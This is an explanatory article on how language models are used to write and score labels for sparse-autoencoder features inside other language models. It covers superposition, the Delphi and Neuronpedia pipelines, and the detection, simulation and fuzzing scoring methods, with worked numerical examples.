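# Automatic Labelling of Language-Model Features, and Why Abstract and Compositional Features Are Hard to Label

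## Features inside a language model and why they need labels

Automatic labelling uses one language model to describe the inside of another. Researchers split a model's internal activity into many units, called features, and collect pieces of text on which each feature is active. A second language model then writes a short description of what those texts have in common, for instance "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. It was first applied to neurons in 2023, when researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Neurons proved hard to describe, and much of the work has since moved to features.

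### Neurons and polysemanticity

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. For every token, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer reads this list and adds to its values. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. It has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and several thousand in larger ones. Each layer also contains a feed-forward block, which expands the list (typically to four times its length), applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and shrinks the result back. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one entry of that expanded list. A neuron fires on a token when its value is positive.

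To label a neuron, one can gather the texts on which it fires and name what they share. This is easy when the neuron stands for one recognisable thing, but often the texts share nothing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and the best description anyone can write of it is a list. Polysemanticity also makes individual concepts harder to find. When the same researchers looked for a neuron that tracks Arabic script, the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part.

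### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Toy Models of Superposition* using networks small enough to understand completely. Suppose that every property a model represents ("this is Korean", "this is a legal document") has its own direction in the space of activations, and that the model adds these directions together when a token has several properties. If the directions all had to be at right angles, a space with $n$ dimensions would have room for only $n$ properties. But the number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$, so a model can store many more properties than it has neurons. Each neuron is one axis of the space, and many directions have a small component along any given axis, so the neuron fires for all of those properties.

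Crowding causes what Elhage and colleagues call interference, which means that when one property is present, its neighbours register faintly too. Interference does little harm if each property is rare, because two that overlap will seldom turn up on the same token. In their simplest experiment, they trained a tiny network to store five properties in two numbers, and varied how often each property occurred. When the properties were common, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five in a regular pentagon, even though neighbours in that arrangement are 72 degrees apart and each picks up about 0.31 of the other's strength.

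These are toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much would carry over to real ones. Superposition is also probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example in which a model has a single neuron that can only be on or off, and there are four equally likely situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and assigns equal probability to the other three tokens otherwise, for an average prediction loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron fires in the first two situations, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and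 colleagues concluded that building a model with monosemantic neurons was not workable, and that it made more sense to train a model as usual and decompose its activations afterwards.

### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for pulling them apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary belongs to one feature. (Many papers also use "feature" for the properties the model itself represents. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, call the autoencoder's units "latents" to keep the two apart.)

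An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes how active each of the $F$ features is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers that the SAE learns in training, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{b}$:

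$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, averaged over a very large number of activation vectors. This is the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{j} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2 \, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

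The first term measures the entry-by-entry error between the reconstructed vector and the original. The second penalizes activations so that most features stay at zero on most tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the length $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match, which would change nothing else. Many newer SAEs enforce sparsity more directly. Some keep only the $K$ largest activations on each token, and others set activations below a learned threshold to zero.

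A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. Take an activation vector with two entries, $\mathbf{x} = (2, 1)$, and an SAE with three features, whose directions are $\mathbf{d}_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$, $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$ and $\mathbf{d}_3 = (-1, 0)$. For simplicity let the encoder use the same three directions, and set the constants to zero. Then:

- $f_1 = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$
- $f_2 = 0.8 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 1 = 1$
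- $f_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2) = 0$

Features 1 and 2 are active and feature 3 is inactive. The decoder returns $2\,(0.6, 0.8) + 1\,(0.8, -0.6) = (2, 1)$, which matches the original, so the only loss is the sparsity penalty of $3\lambda$. Feature 1 contributes 1.2 to the first entry of $\mathbf{x}$, and feature 2 contributes 0.8. Someone who looked only at that entry would see one unit responding to two unrelated things, which is a small example of polysemanticity. Features can also interfere with each other, because three directions cannot all be perpendicular in two dimensions. If features 1 and 3 should both be active at strength 1, their directions add up to $(-0.4, 0.8)$, and the encoder returns 0.4 for each instead of 1. This error hardly matters if the two features almost never occur together.

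### Millions of directions without names

Training produces a list of directions and a way to compute how active each one is. The loss has no term for meaning, so the resulting features are identified only by number. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in its dictionary, and it has a name only because people looked at the texts that activate it.

The dictionaries are far too large for people to label every feature by hand. Bricken and colleagues started from 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves nearly twelve million that did.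 Public releases contain more dictionaries, but each is smaller. McDougall and colleagues cover every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen Team, does the same for seven Qwen models, with 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer. One of those models has 64 layers with about 80,000 features each, so labelling every feature once would require more than five million labels.

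At one minute per feature, a person would need more than eight years of full-time work to label a million features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) put the cost of labelling that many with a language model at about \$200. The work must be repeated for every new model, because researchers currently train and describe a separate dictionary for each. *SharedSAE* (2026) offers a way to avoid this by using one dictionary for several models. A new model can be attached to it without changing the existing descriptions.

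Language models play three roles in the procedure. The subject model is the one whose features researchers want to describe. The explainer reads texts on which a feature is active and writes the label. The scorer uses the label to predict where the feature is active in further texts, and researchers grade the label by comparing these predictions with the recorded activations. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, a feature was active on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat" and on the word "regression". The explainer labelled it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often marking a return or reversal. The scorer then had to use this label to distinguish other texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. The explainer is usually a stronger model than the subject (Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus describe features of Claude 3 Sonnet),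 and one model can serve as both explainer and scorer.

### Easy features, abstract features and compositional features

Some features hardly need an explainer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes features that fire only on full stops, or only on the token "the". Anyone can label these from a few examples with the active token highlighted.

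An abstract feature tracks a property of meaning or situation that many different wordings can express. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has features for sarcasm and for errors in computer code. The sarcastic remarks "Oh good, another meeting" and "he's a real genius, that one" have no words in common, and each could be sincere in another context. Similarly, a misspelled variable and a division by zero are both code errors but look nothing alike. Highlighting the active tokens does not help much with such features, because the property the examples share is not written in any of them.

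A compositional feature responds to a condition with several parts, such as "A in context B" or "A except C". Bricken and colleagues found a feature for the word "the" in mathematical writing. Cunningham and colleagues found one that fires on the apostrophe in "I'll" and "they'll", and a separate one for the apostrophe in "don't" and "won't". Such features are hard to label because a label may leave out one of these parts. For example, one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries contains more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in its own contexts. The label "the word 'the'" would be true of all of them, so it wouldn't distinguish between them.

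A feature can be both abstract and compositional. Templeton and colleagues describe one that is active on the name of a function when that function adds numbers. It fires on `bar` if `bar` is defined to add, but not if `bar` is defined to multiply. If `bar` calls a second function, whether the feature fires depends on what the second function does. The token is the same in every case, so the label has to describe how the token relates to code elsewhere in the text.

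### A label is a hypothesis

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a feature description as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves. Researchers who generate artificial data from directions they chose can check whether an SAE recovers those directions, but nobody has the true list for a real language model. Even the definition of a network's basic properties is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and adopted one that they admitted was slightly circular. Without a true list, the only way to test a label is to derive predictions from it and see whether the feature behaves accordingly.

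Templeton and colleagues labelled their code-error feature by hand. They first saw it fire on a Python function in which someone had typed "rihgt" for "right". The labels "typos in Python", "typos" and "typos in code" all fit that example, but further tests ruled them out. The feature also fired on the same typo in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on "turn rihgt" in a set of walking directions, so it did not respond to typos in general. It did fire on a division by zero and on a function call with invalid input, where every word is spelled correctly, so "typos in code" was too narrow, which left "errors in code".

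Even the surviving label is imprecise. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other features respond to particular kinds of coding error, and they do not claim that this one covers every kind. It is also hard to interpret a feature's failure to activate, because a more specialised feature sometimes activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general one would be expected to cover. This is known as feature absorption. Features also activate to different degrees. The Golden Gate Bridge feature activates strongly on almost nothing except the bridge, and weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, so whether "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" is the right label depends partly on how weak an activation one counts.

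## How a language model writes a label

### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2 XL

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 9 May 2023) was the first study to label a whole model this way. It used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 6,400 such neurons each.

A team at OpenAI first ran a large collection of text through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on every token. For each neuron, GPT-4 then received the few excerpts with the highest activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. The excerpts were listed one token per line, each followed by a tab and the neuron's activation on that token. Later accounts give different numbers of excerpts. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), who reran OpenAI's code for *The Importance of Prompt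 Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, give 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, of which GPT-4 received the top five. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) give 50,000 excerpts and the top twenty.

To grade a label, the team had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the label alone and measured how closely the predictions followed the recorded values. A perfect match scores 1, and a label that carries no information scores about 0. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Lee and colleagues found that the thousand best-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. Scores fell steeply when the team labelled neurons in larger models, according to Atkinson and Feucht.

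OpenAI named three changes that raised the scores. The first was to have GPT-4 revise its labels. GPT-4 proposed texts that might contradict a label, the team checked how the neuron behaved on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the label based on the results. The second was to use a larger model to write the labels, although even GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people. The third was to train the subject model with a different activation function, which doesn't help explain a model that has already been trained.

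The team acknowledged that a neuron's behaviour may be too complicated for one short sentence, either because the neuron is polysemantic or because it tracks something people have no word for. The labels also describe only the text that makes a neuron fire, not what its firing causes. A neuron that fires on full stops might be preparing the model to write a capital letter or counting sentences, and it would get the same label either way. Since a label only records a correlation, even a high-scoring one could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. According to the paper's contribution notes, Leo Gao, who found a "don't stop" neuron, was also the first on the team to notice that GPT-4's labels were too broad.

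### From neurons to sparse features

Some of the low scores came from choosing to label neurons. Bills and colleagues showed this themselves in an experiment that Atkinson and Feucht describe. They started from a random direction in activation space, had GPT-4 label it, shifted the direction to fit the label better, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions averaged 0.718, while the neurons averaged 0.147. The comparison is biased towards the directions, because the procedure adjusted them to raise this score, but it still showed that the network contained directions that were far easier to put into words than its neurons were.

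Sparse autoencoders find such directions without using labels, so a good score for their features is better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues applied OpenAI's procedure to SAE features in 2023. That same year, Bricken and colleagues gave the explainer 49 examples from different parts of a feature's activation range instead of only the strongest examples, according to a July 2024 blog post by EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source tools. Templeton and colleagues used a similar method on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

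Paulo and colleagues later compared labels for features with labels for neurons, using a scoring task on which guessing gets 50% right. With labels for the features of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the scorer's median accuracy was 83%. With labels for the same model's neurons it was 53%, even though the researchers had made the neurons sparser by counting only the 32 most active ones on each token. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 74% and 59%.

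### The Delphi pipeline

Paulo and colleagues released their code as an open-source library, Delphi. Its procedure for writing a label has few steps, and most of the choices concern what to show the explainer.

The first step is to collect activations. The researchers ran the subject model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public text corpus, in pieces of 256 tokens. This step determines which features can get a label. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never fired on this text, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. When the researchers used the Pile, a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the share that never fired on RedPajama-v2 fell to 5%.

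Next, the program picks 40 activating examples for each feature. Each is 32 tokens long, and the active token can be anywhere in it. Short examples keep the prompt short, but a feature that depends on text a page earlier will look arbitrary in them. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to miss such features and left them for later work.

The examples then go into a prompt. OpenAI's column of tokens and numbers was long and hard to read, and Lee and colleagues showed that plainer layouts work at least as well. Their best layout gave the excerpt as ordinary text, followed by a list of its most active tokens. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959 and clearly improved the labels that GPT-3.5 wrote. Delphi uses a similar layout, which shows each excerpt as ordinary text with double angle brackets around the active tokens, then lists the activation strengths in parentheses.

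The instructions tell the explainer that it is "a meticulous AI researcher" looking for patterns in language. It must write one concise description and may ignore uninformative examples. It must not list possible answers or mention the brackets. The instructions include a few worked examples. In one, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The explainer is therefore given an example of a label with two parts, a kind of phrase and a kind of context. It puts its description on the last line of its reply, after a fixed tag, and a program copies it from there.

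Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a mid-sized open model, as the explainer and varied how they prompted it. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 40 raised the median accuracy on whole excerpts from 71% to 74%, but using 60 gave no further gain. Leaving out the activation strengths lowered accuracy by about a point. Having the explainer reason step by step made no real difference and took much longer, so they dropped it. In earlier tests by EleutherAI, step-by-step reasoning had made labels vaguer because the explainer focused on irrelevant details.

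Cost explains many of these choices. In EleutherAI's version of the pipeline, one label required about 960 tokens of input and 30 of output. At July 2024 prices, a million labels would have cost \$160 with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and \$3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models available.

A person might sum up the excerpts for the returning and reversing feature, from the previous section, as "going back". The explainer's label includes this idea, but only as something that is often the case. The label is too broad, because its opening words, about directional movement or change, would also fit "moved forward" or "climbed up". Its grammar is also too narrow. It names prepositions and verbs, but "regression" is a noun, and so is "return" in another excerpt, "and a return of responsibility". A scorer could still do well with this label if the other excerpts were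 about frozen pizza and kindergarten, as some are in Paulo and colleagues' illustration.

### How the choice of examples shapes the label

The explainer receives only its instructions and the excerpts. A researcher can choose the excerpts on which the feature fires most strongly, as OpenAI did with neurons, or sample from the feature's whole range of activations. Paulo and colleagues tried both on the same features and found that labels from the top examples were narrower and clearer than labels from the whole range, which were sometimes too vague to use.

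One case is a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B. From the top examples, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. From a random sample, it wrote a clumsier but more accurate label that covered buffers, zones and cushions as well as "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The scorer classified 93% of whole excerpts correctly with this label, against 74% with the first. The feature apparently responds partly to the letters "buff", which the top examples alone could not show.

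For a feature in layer 32, by contrast, the top examples produced the better label. It described food, often leftovers, and eating, serving or storing it, and the scorer classified 89% of excerpts correctly with it. The random sample included weak activations, which obscured this pattern. From that sample, the explainer wrote that the tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That describes almost any English sentence, and the scorer's accuracy with this label was 54%, barely better than guessing.

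Across several hundred features, the differences between the methods were small. Labels written from top examples had a median accuracy of 72% on whole excerpts, compared with 74% for labels written from random samples or from a fixed number of examples from each part of the range. Labels from top examples were better at ruling out inactive text, but they lost accuracy faster on text that activates the feature only weakly.

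Paulo and colleagues drew their test excerpts evenly from all ten tenths of the activation range. This favours labels that the explainer wrote from the same mixture, so the result does not establish that sampling from the whole range is better in general. EleutherAI had found the same advantage in GPT-2 and explained it the same way. The narrow label may be more useful to someone who only wants to know what a feature means when it fires strongly, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does on the bridge itself.

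Many researchers now mix a feature's strongest examples with others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes using up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) combines the ten strongest examples with fifteen on which the feature is inactive, and limits the label to fewer than 20 words. Inactive examples could in principle keep the explainer from writing too broad a label, but to help much they would have to nearly meet the feature's real condition, which random text rarely does.

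A label's score also depends partly on chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the whole procedure on the same features with new random samples of activating examples. The ten features that scored best in one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best in the next. The wording of the labels changed little between conditions, so much of this instability probably comes from the excerpts used for grading. A high score in a single run is still weak evidence that a particular feature has a good label.

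### Neuronpedia and the explainers in use

Most people come across feature labels on Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers publish dictionaries. Each feature has a page with its label, its strongest examples and the tokens it makes more likely, and visitors can enter their own text to see whether the feature fires. They can also search over 50 million features and other directions, including by the meaning of the label, so a feature with a wrong label is hard to find by searching for what it actually does.

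The labels on Neuronpedia come from several prompts and many models. The site's oldest method, *oai_token-act-pair*, is OpenAI's 2023 prompt with support for newer models, and people have run it with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, among others. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a second method, which the site added in June 2025. This method shows the explainer 24 tokens around each activation peak, the tokens right after the peak, and the ten tokens whose probability the feature raises most. It also pushes for very short answers. For one feature, it produced the label "sounds", where the old prompt had produced a 23-word description. Lin warned that the method might do worse on subtle patterns over longer stretches of text, but had not yet found a case.

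A third prompt, Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, gives fewer instructions and relies more on the explainer's ability. It is meant for models at least as capable as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The site has used it with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models, to label units of Gemma 3 27B. The results are uneven. One label consists of several hundred words of the explainer's reasoning and stops before reaching an answer. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up 140 Gemma 3 features on the site and found labels for only 113, all written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

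Labels on the site can also be more abstract than the feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives the example of a feature labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states" that always activates most strongly on the token "forever".

Research papers from 2026 mostly use explainers of the same class. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* used GPT-4o. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, and tested each model's labels with the other. van der Ben and colleagues compared Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) used three labels per feature, from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Having tens of thousands of features or more to label gives researchers a strong reason to choose a cheap explainer.

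### Whether a stronger explainer helps

Larger explainer models write better labels, up to a point. In 2023, OpenAI found that scores rose with the explainer's size, though Atkinson and Feucht call the improvement slow. Results from Lee and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit came from coping better with an awkward prompt. In a blind comparison, they rated labels from 1 to 5. With OpenAI's original prompt layout, GPT-3.5's labels averaged 3.5 and GPT-4's averaged 4.4. With a plainer layout, GPT-3.5's average rose to 4.3 and GPT-4's stayed at 4.4, so most of the gap disappeared.

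Paulo and colleagues also found a plateau. Moving from Llama 3.1 8B to the 70B version raised the median accuracy on whole excerpts from 70% to 74%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 75%, and a human who labelled 100 features reached 74%. On OpenAI's older test, in which the scorer predicts an activation for each token, the human scored 0.36, Claude 0.30 and the larger Llama 0.29. The researchers said they had not tuned the prompt for Claude.

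The best evidence that stronger explainers help comes from *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested Neuronpedia labels written by GPT-4o mini (the site's default), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another model wrote new texts to fit each label, and the researchers checked whether those texts activated the feature. The table gives the percentage that did, for two layers in each of three subject models.

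| Subject model | Layer | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | first tested | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | second tested | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | first tested | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | second tested | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | first tested | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | second tested | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 |

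For the two smaller subject models, the stronger explainers raised the success rate by more than half, and in one layer nearly doubled it. They helped much less for Gemma 2 27B, and in one layer GPT-5's labels did slightly worse than the default ones. Claude also gave unrelated features near-identical labels less often, with the rate falling from 15.9% to 6.7% on the paper's measure.

This does not quite contradict the plateau, because GPT-4o mini is probably a weaker starting point than Llama 3.1 70B was, and the test is harder. A scorer can often tell active excerpts from random ones with a loose label, but a text written from a loose label will usually fail to activate the feature. Neuronpedia also stores labels from different prompts, so some of the gain may come from the prompt rather than the model. For example, one Llama 3.1 feature has a label written by GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's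 old prompt and another written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a different prompt that shows the top 20 examples.

Strong explainers still make basic mistakes. In one case from He and colleagues, GPT-5 labelled a feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". A sentence full of such verbs did not activate the feature, but a sentence listing invented film titles containing the word "Hates" activated it to about four times its recorded maximum. GPT-5 had identified the verb form but missed the specific word and its use in film titles. Newer models also do not always agree with older ones. For one unit of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia shows two unscored labels generated from the same prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's label is "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5's is about a particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals.

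Sometimes the explainer lacks the information it needs. Lin describes a feature that Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled "citation numbers" when it was given only the text and the feature's activations. The token after each activation peak was always "8", and once the prompt also listed those tokens, the new label was "say 8".

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, seem to be the newest general-purpose models tested as explainers in a published comparison, so we don't yet know whether the gains in He and colleagues' table continue with the models of late 2026.

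A better explainer can only fix failures that the explainer caused, and these may be the minority. Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to examine features of Gemma 2 9B and decide what had gone wrong when the labels were bad. In 61 judgements, the researchers found no coherent pattern in the feature's examples, and in 20 they found a pattern that all three explainers had missed. The samples were small and deliberately included hard cases. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the features without a coherent pattern may include output features, which look like noise to anyone who reads only the text that activates them.

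## How a label is scored

A label is good if someone who has read only the label can tell which texts will activate the feature. Scoring tests this with a language model, called the scorer, in place of a person. Scoring methods differ in what the scorer predicts and which texts it receives, and both choices affect which faults in a label a score can reveal.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

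*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses an image model to show how a label can be too broad or too narrow. Suppose a neuron fires on pets, and the test consists of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" fits all three pictures that activate the neuron, so its recall (the share of activating inputs that the label fits) is 100%. But it also fits the other three, so its precision (the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron) is only 50%. The label "dog" has 100% precision but 67% recall, while "pet" has 100% on both.

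EleutherAI gives a similar example for language models, in which a feature fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. The table below shows how a scorer would use the broad label on ten imaginary passages. Each word counts as one token, and the feature does not fire on any word except "stop". The scorer predicts the maximum, 10, wherever "stop" appears.

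| Passage | Recorded activation on "stop" | Predicted activation on "stop" | Does the scorer expect the passage to activate the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| please don't stop now | 8 | 10 | yes |
| they won't stop talking | 10 | 10 | yes |
| we don't stop here | 6 | 10 | yes |
| it won't stop raining | 8 | 10 | yes |
| don't stop the music | 8 | 10 | yes |
| the next bus stop | 0 | 10 | yes |
| he had to stop | 0 | 10 | yes |
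| fresh bread every morning | no "stop" | no "stop" | no |
| the match ended early | no "stop" | no "stop" | no |
| my sister plays chess | no "stop" | no "stop" | no |

### Detection

In detection, the scorer only judges whether a passage activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues give it a label and five passages at a time, with nothing marked, and it outputs 1 or 0 for each. In the example, the scorer is right about eight of the ten passages, so the label's detection score is 80%. Its recall is 100% and its precision is five out of seven, or 71%. The narrow label would also score 80%, because the scorer would miss the two passages with "won't" but wrongly accept none. A detection score alone therefore doesn't show whether a label is too broad or too narrow.

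The score also depends on the mix of passages. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature, and random labels had a median score of 51%. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used benchmark for comparing sparse autoencoders, used ten random passages and four that activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the scoring step, in which the scorer lists the passages it expects to be active or answers "None". If the feature is silent on all ten random passages, a scorer that always answers "None" gets 71%. A score of 74%, which is typical in Paulo and colleagues' tests, would be only three points higher. EleutherAI's test also had unequal groups, but it used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active passages and the accuracy on inactive ones, so always answering "no"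 gets 50%.

Balanced accuracy is still a poor guide to precision on ordinary text, where most features are rarely active. Suppose a label leads the scorer to accept 90% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 92.5%. If the feature is active in one passage in a thousand, the scorer will accept 90 active passages and about 5,000 inactive ones out of 100,000 ordinary passages. Fewer than 2% of the passages it accepts would activate the feature.

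Detection also doesn't test where in a passage the feature fires, so a label that describes the right kind of text but the wrong word can get a perfect score.

### Simulation

Simulation is the older test, which OpenAI used for its neuron labels in 2023. The scorer predicts an activation between 0 and 10 for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the recorded activations, which OpenAI's code computes over the tokens of all passages together:

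$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the recorded activation on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the prediction, and the bars mark averages. The score depends only on the pattern of the predictions, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged.

The ten passages contain 40 tokens. The recorded activations add up to 40, so their average is 1. The predictions add up to 70, so their average is 1.75. Multiplying each activation by its prediction and adding up the results gives 400. The squared activations add up to 328 and the squared predictions to 700. The score of the broad label is then

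$$r = \frac{400 - 40 \times 1 \times 1.75}{\sqrt{328 - 40 \times 1^2}\;\sqrt{700 - 40 \times 1.75^2}} = \frac{330}{\sqrt{288}\;\sqrt{577.5}} \approx 0.81$$

The correct label, "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", would score 0.99 rather than 1 because the scorer can't predict from the label that the feature fires more strongly in some of these passages than in others. The narrow label would score 0.67. Detection rated the broad and narrow labels equally, but simulation scores the broad one clearly higher. EleutherAI also criticises simulation for this, because a scorer could mark "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation.

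A broad label scores lower when the test includes more passages like "the next bus stop", which contain "stop" but don't activate the feature. Random text rarely contains such passages. If unrelated text replaced the two in this test, the broad label would score 0.99 on simulation and 100% on detection, the same as the correct label.

Researchers usually run simulation on a mixture of a feature's strongest passages and random ones, because a large natural sample would cost too much. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how this affects the score. They made correct descriptions worse, in one test by removing half of the inputs that fit the description and in another by adding inputs that don't fit. A reliable score should drop in both tests. Pearson correlation passed both tests on a natural sample, but not on the mixture.

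A correlation over all tokens also combines two abilities, picking the right passages and picking the right tokens within them. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) re-examined 400 of the neurons OpenAI had labelled in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4's predictions of their activations scored 0.160 on average. Chen then gave every token in a passage the same prediction, the passage's true average activation. These predictions don't distinguish between tokens within a passage, yet they scored 0.288. A simulation score alone therefore doesn't show whether a label identifies the right tokens.

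A label's score also depends on the scorer's ability. When Paulo and colleagues scored labels with three models, the median simulation score was 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.29 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.26 with Llama 3.1 8B.

### Fuzzing

In fuzzing, the scorer receives passages in which some words are marked, and decides whether the marked words fit the label. In some passages the marked tokens are those that activated the feature, and in others they are chosen at random. Paulo and colleagues' instructions to the scorer include a worked example with a label about American football positions, specifically the tight end. A passage with "tight end" marked counts as correct, but passages with "about" and "men" marked, or with "defensive" and "to the" marked, do not, because every marked token has to fit.

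The broad "stop" label does better on this test than on detection, where it scored 80%. Suppose the first five passages in the table have "stop" marked, and the other five have a random word marked, such as "next" in "the next bus stop" and "had" in "he had to stop". The scorer correctly accepts the first five and rejects the rest, so the label scores 100%. The label names the right word but leaves out the context, which would lower its score on this test only if a random mark landed on "stop".

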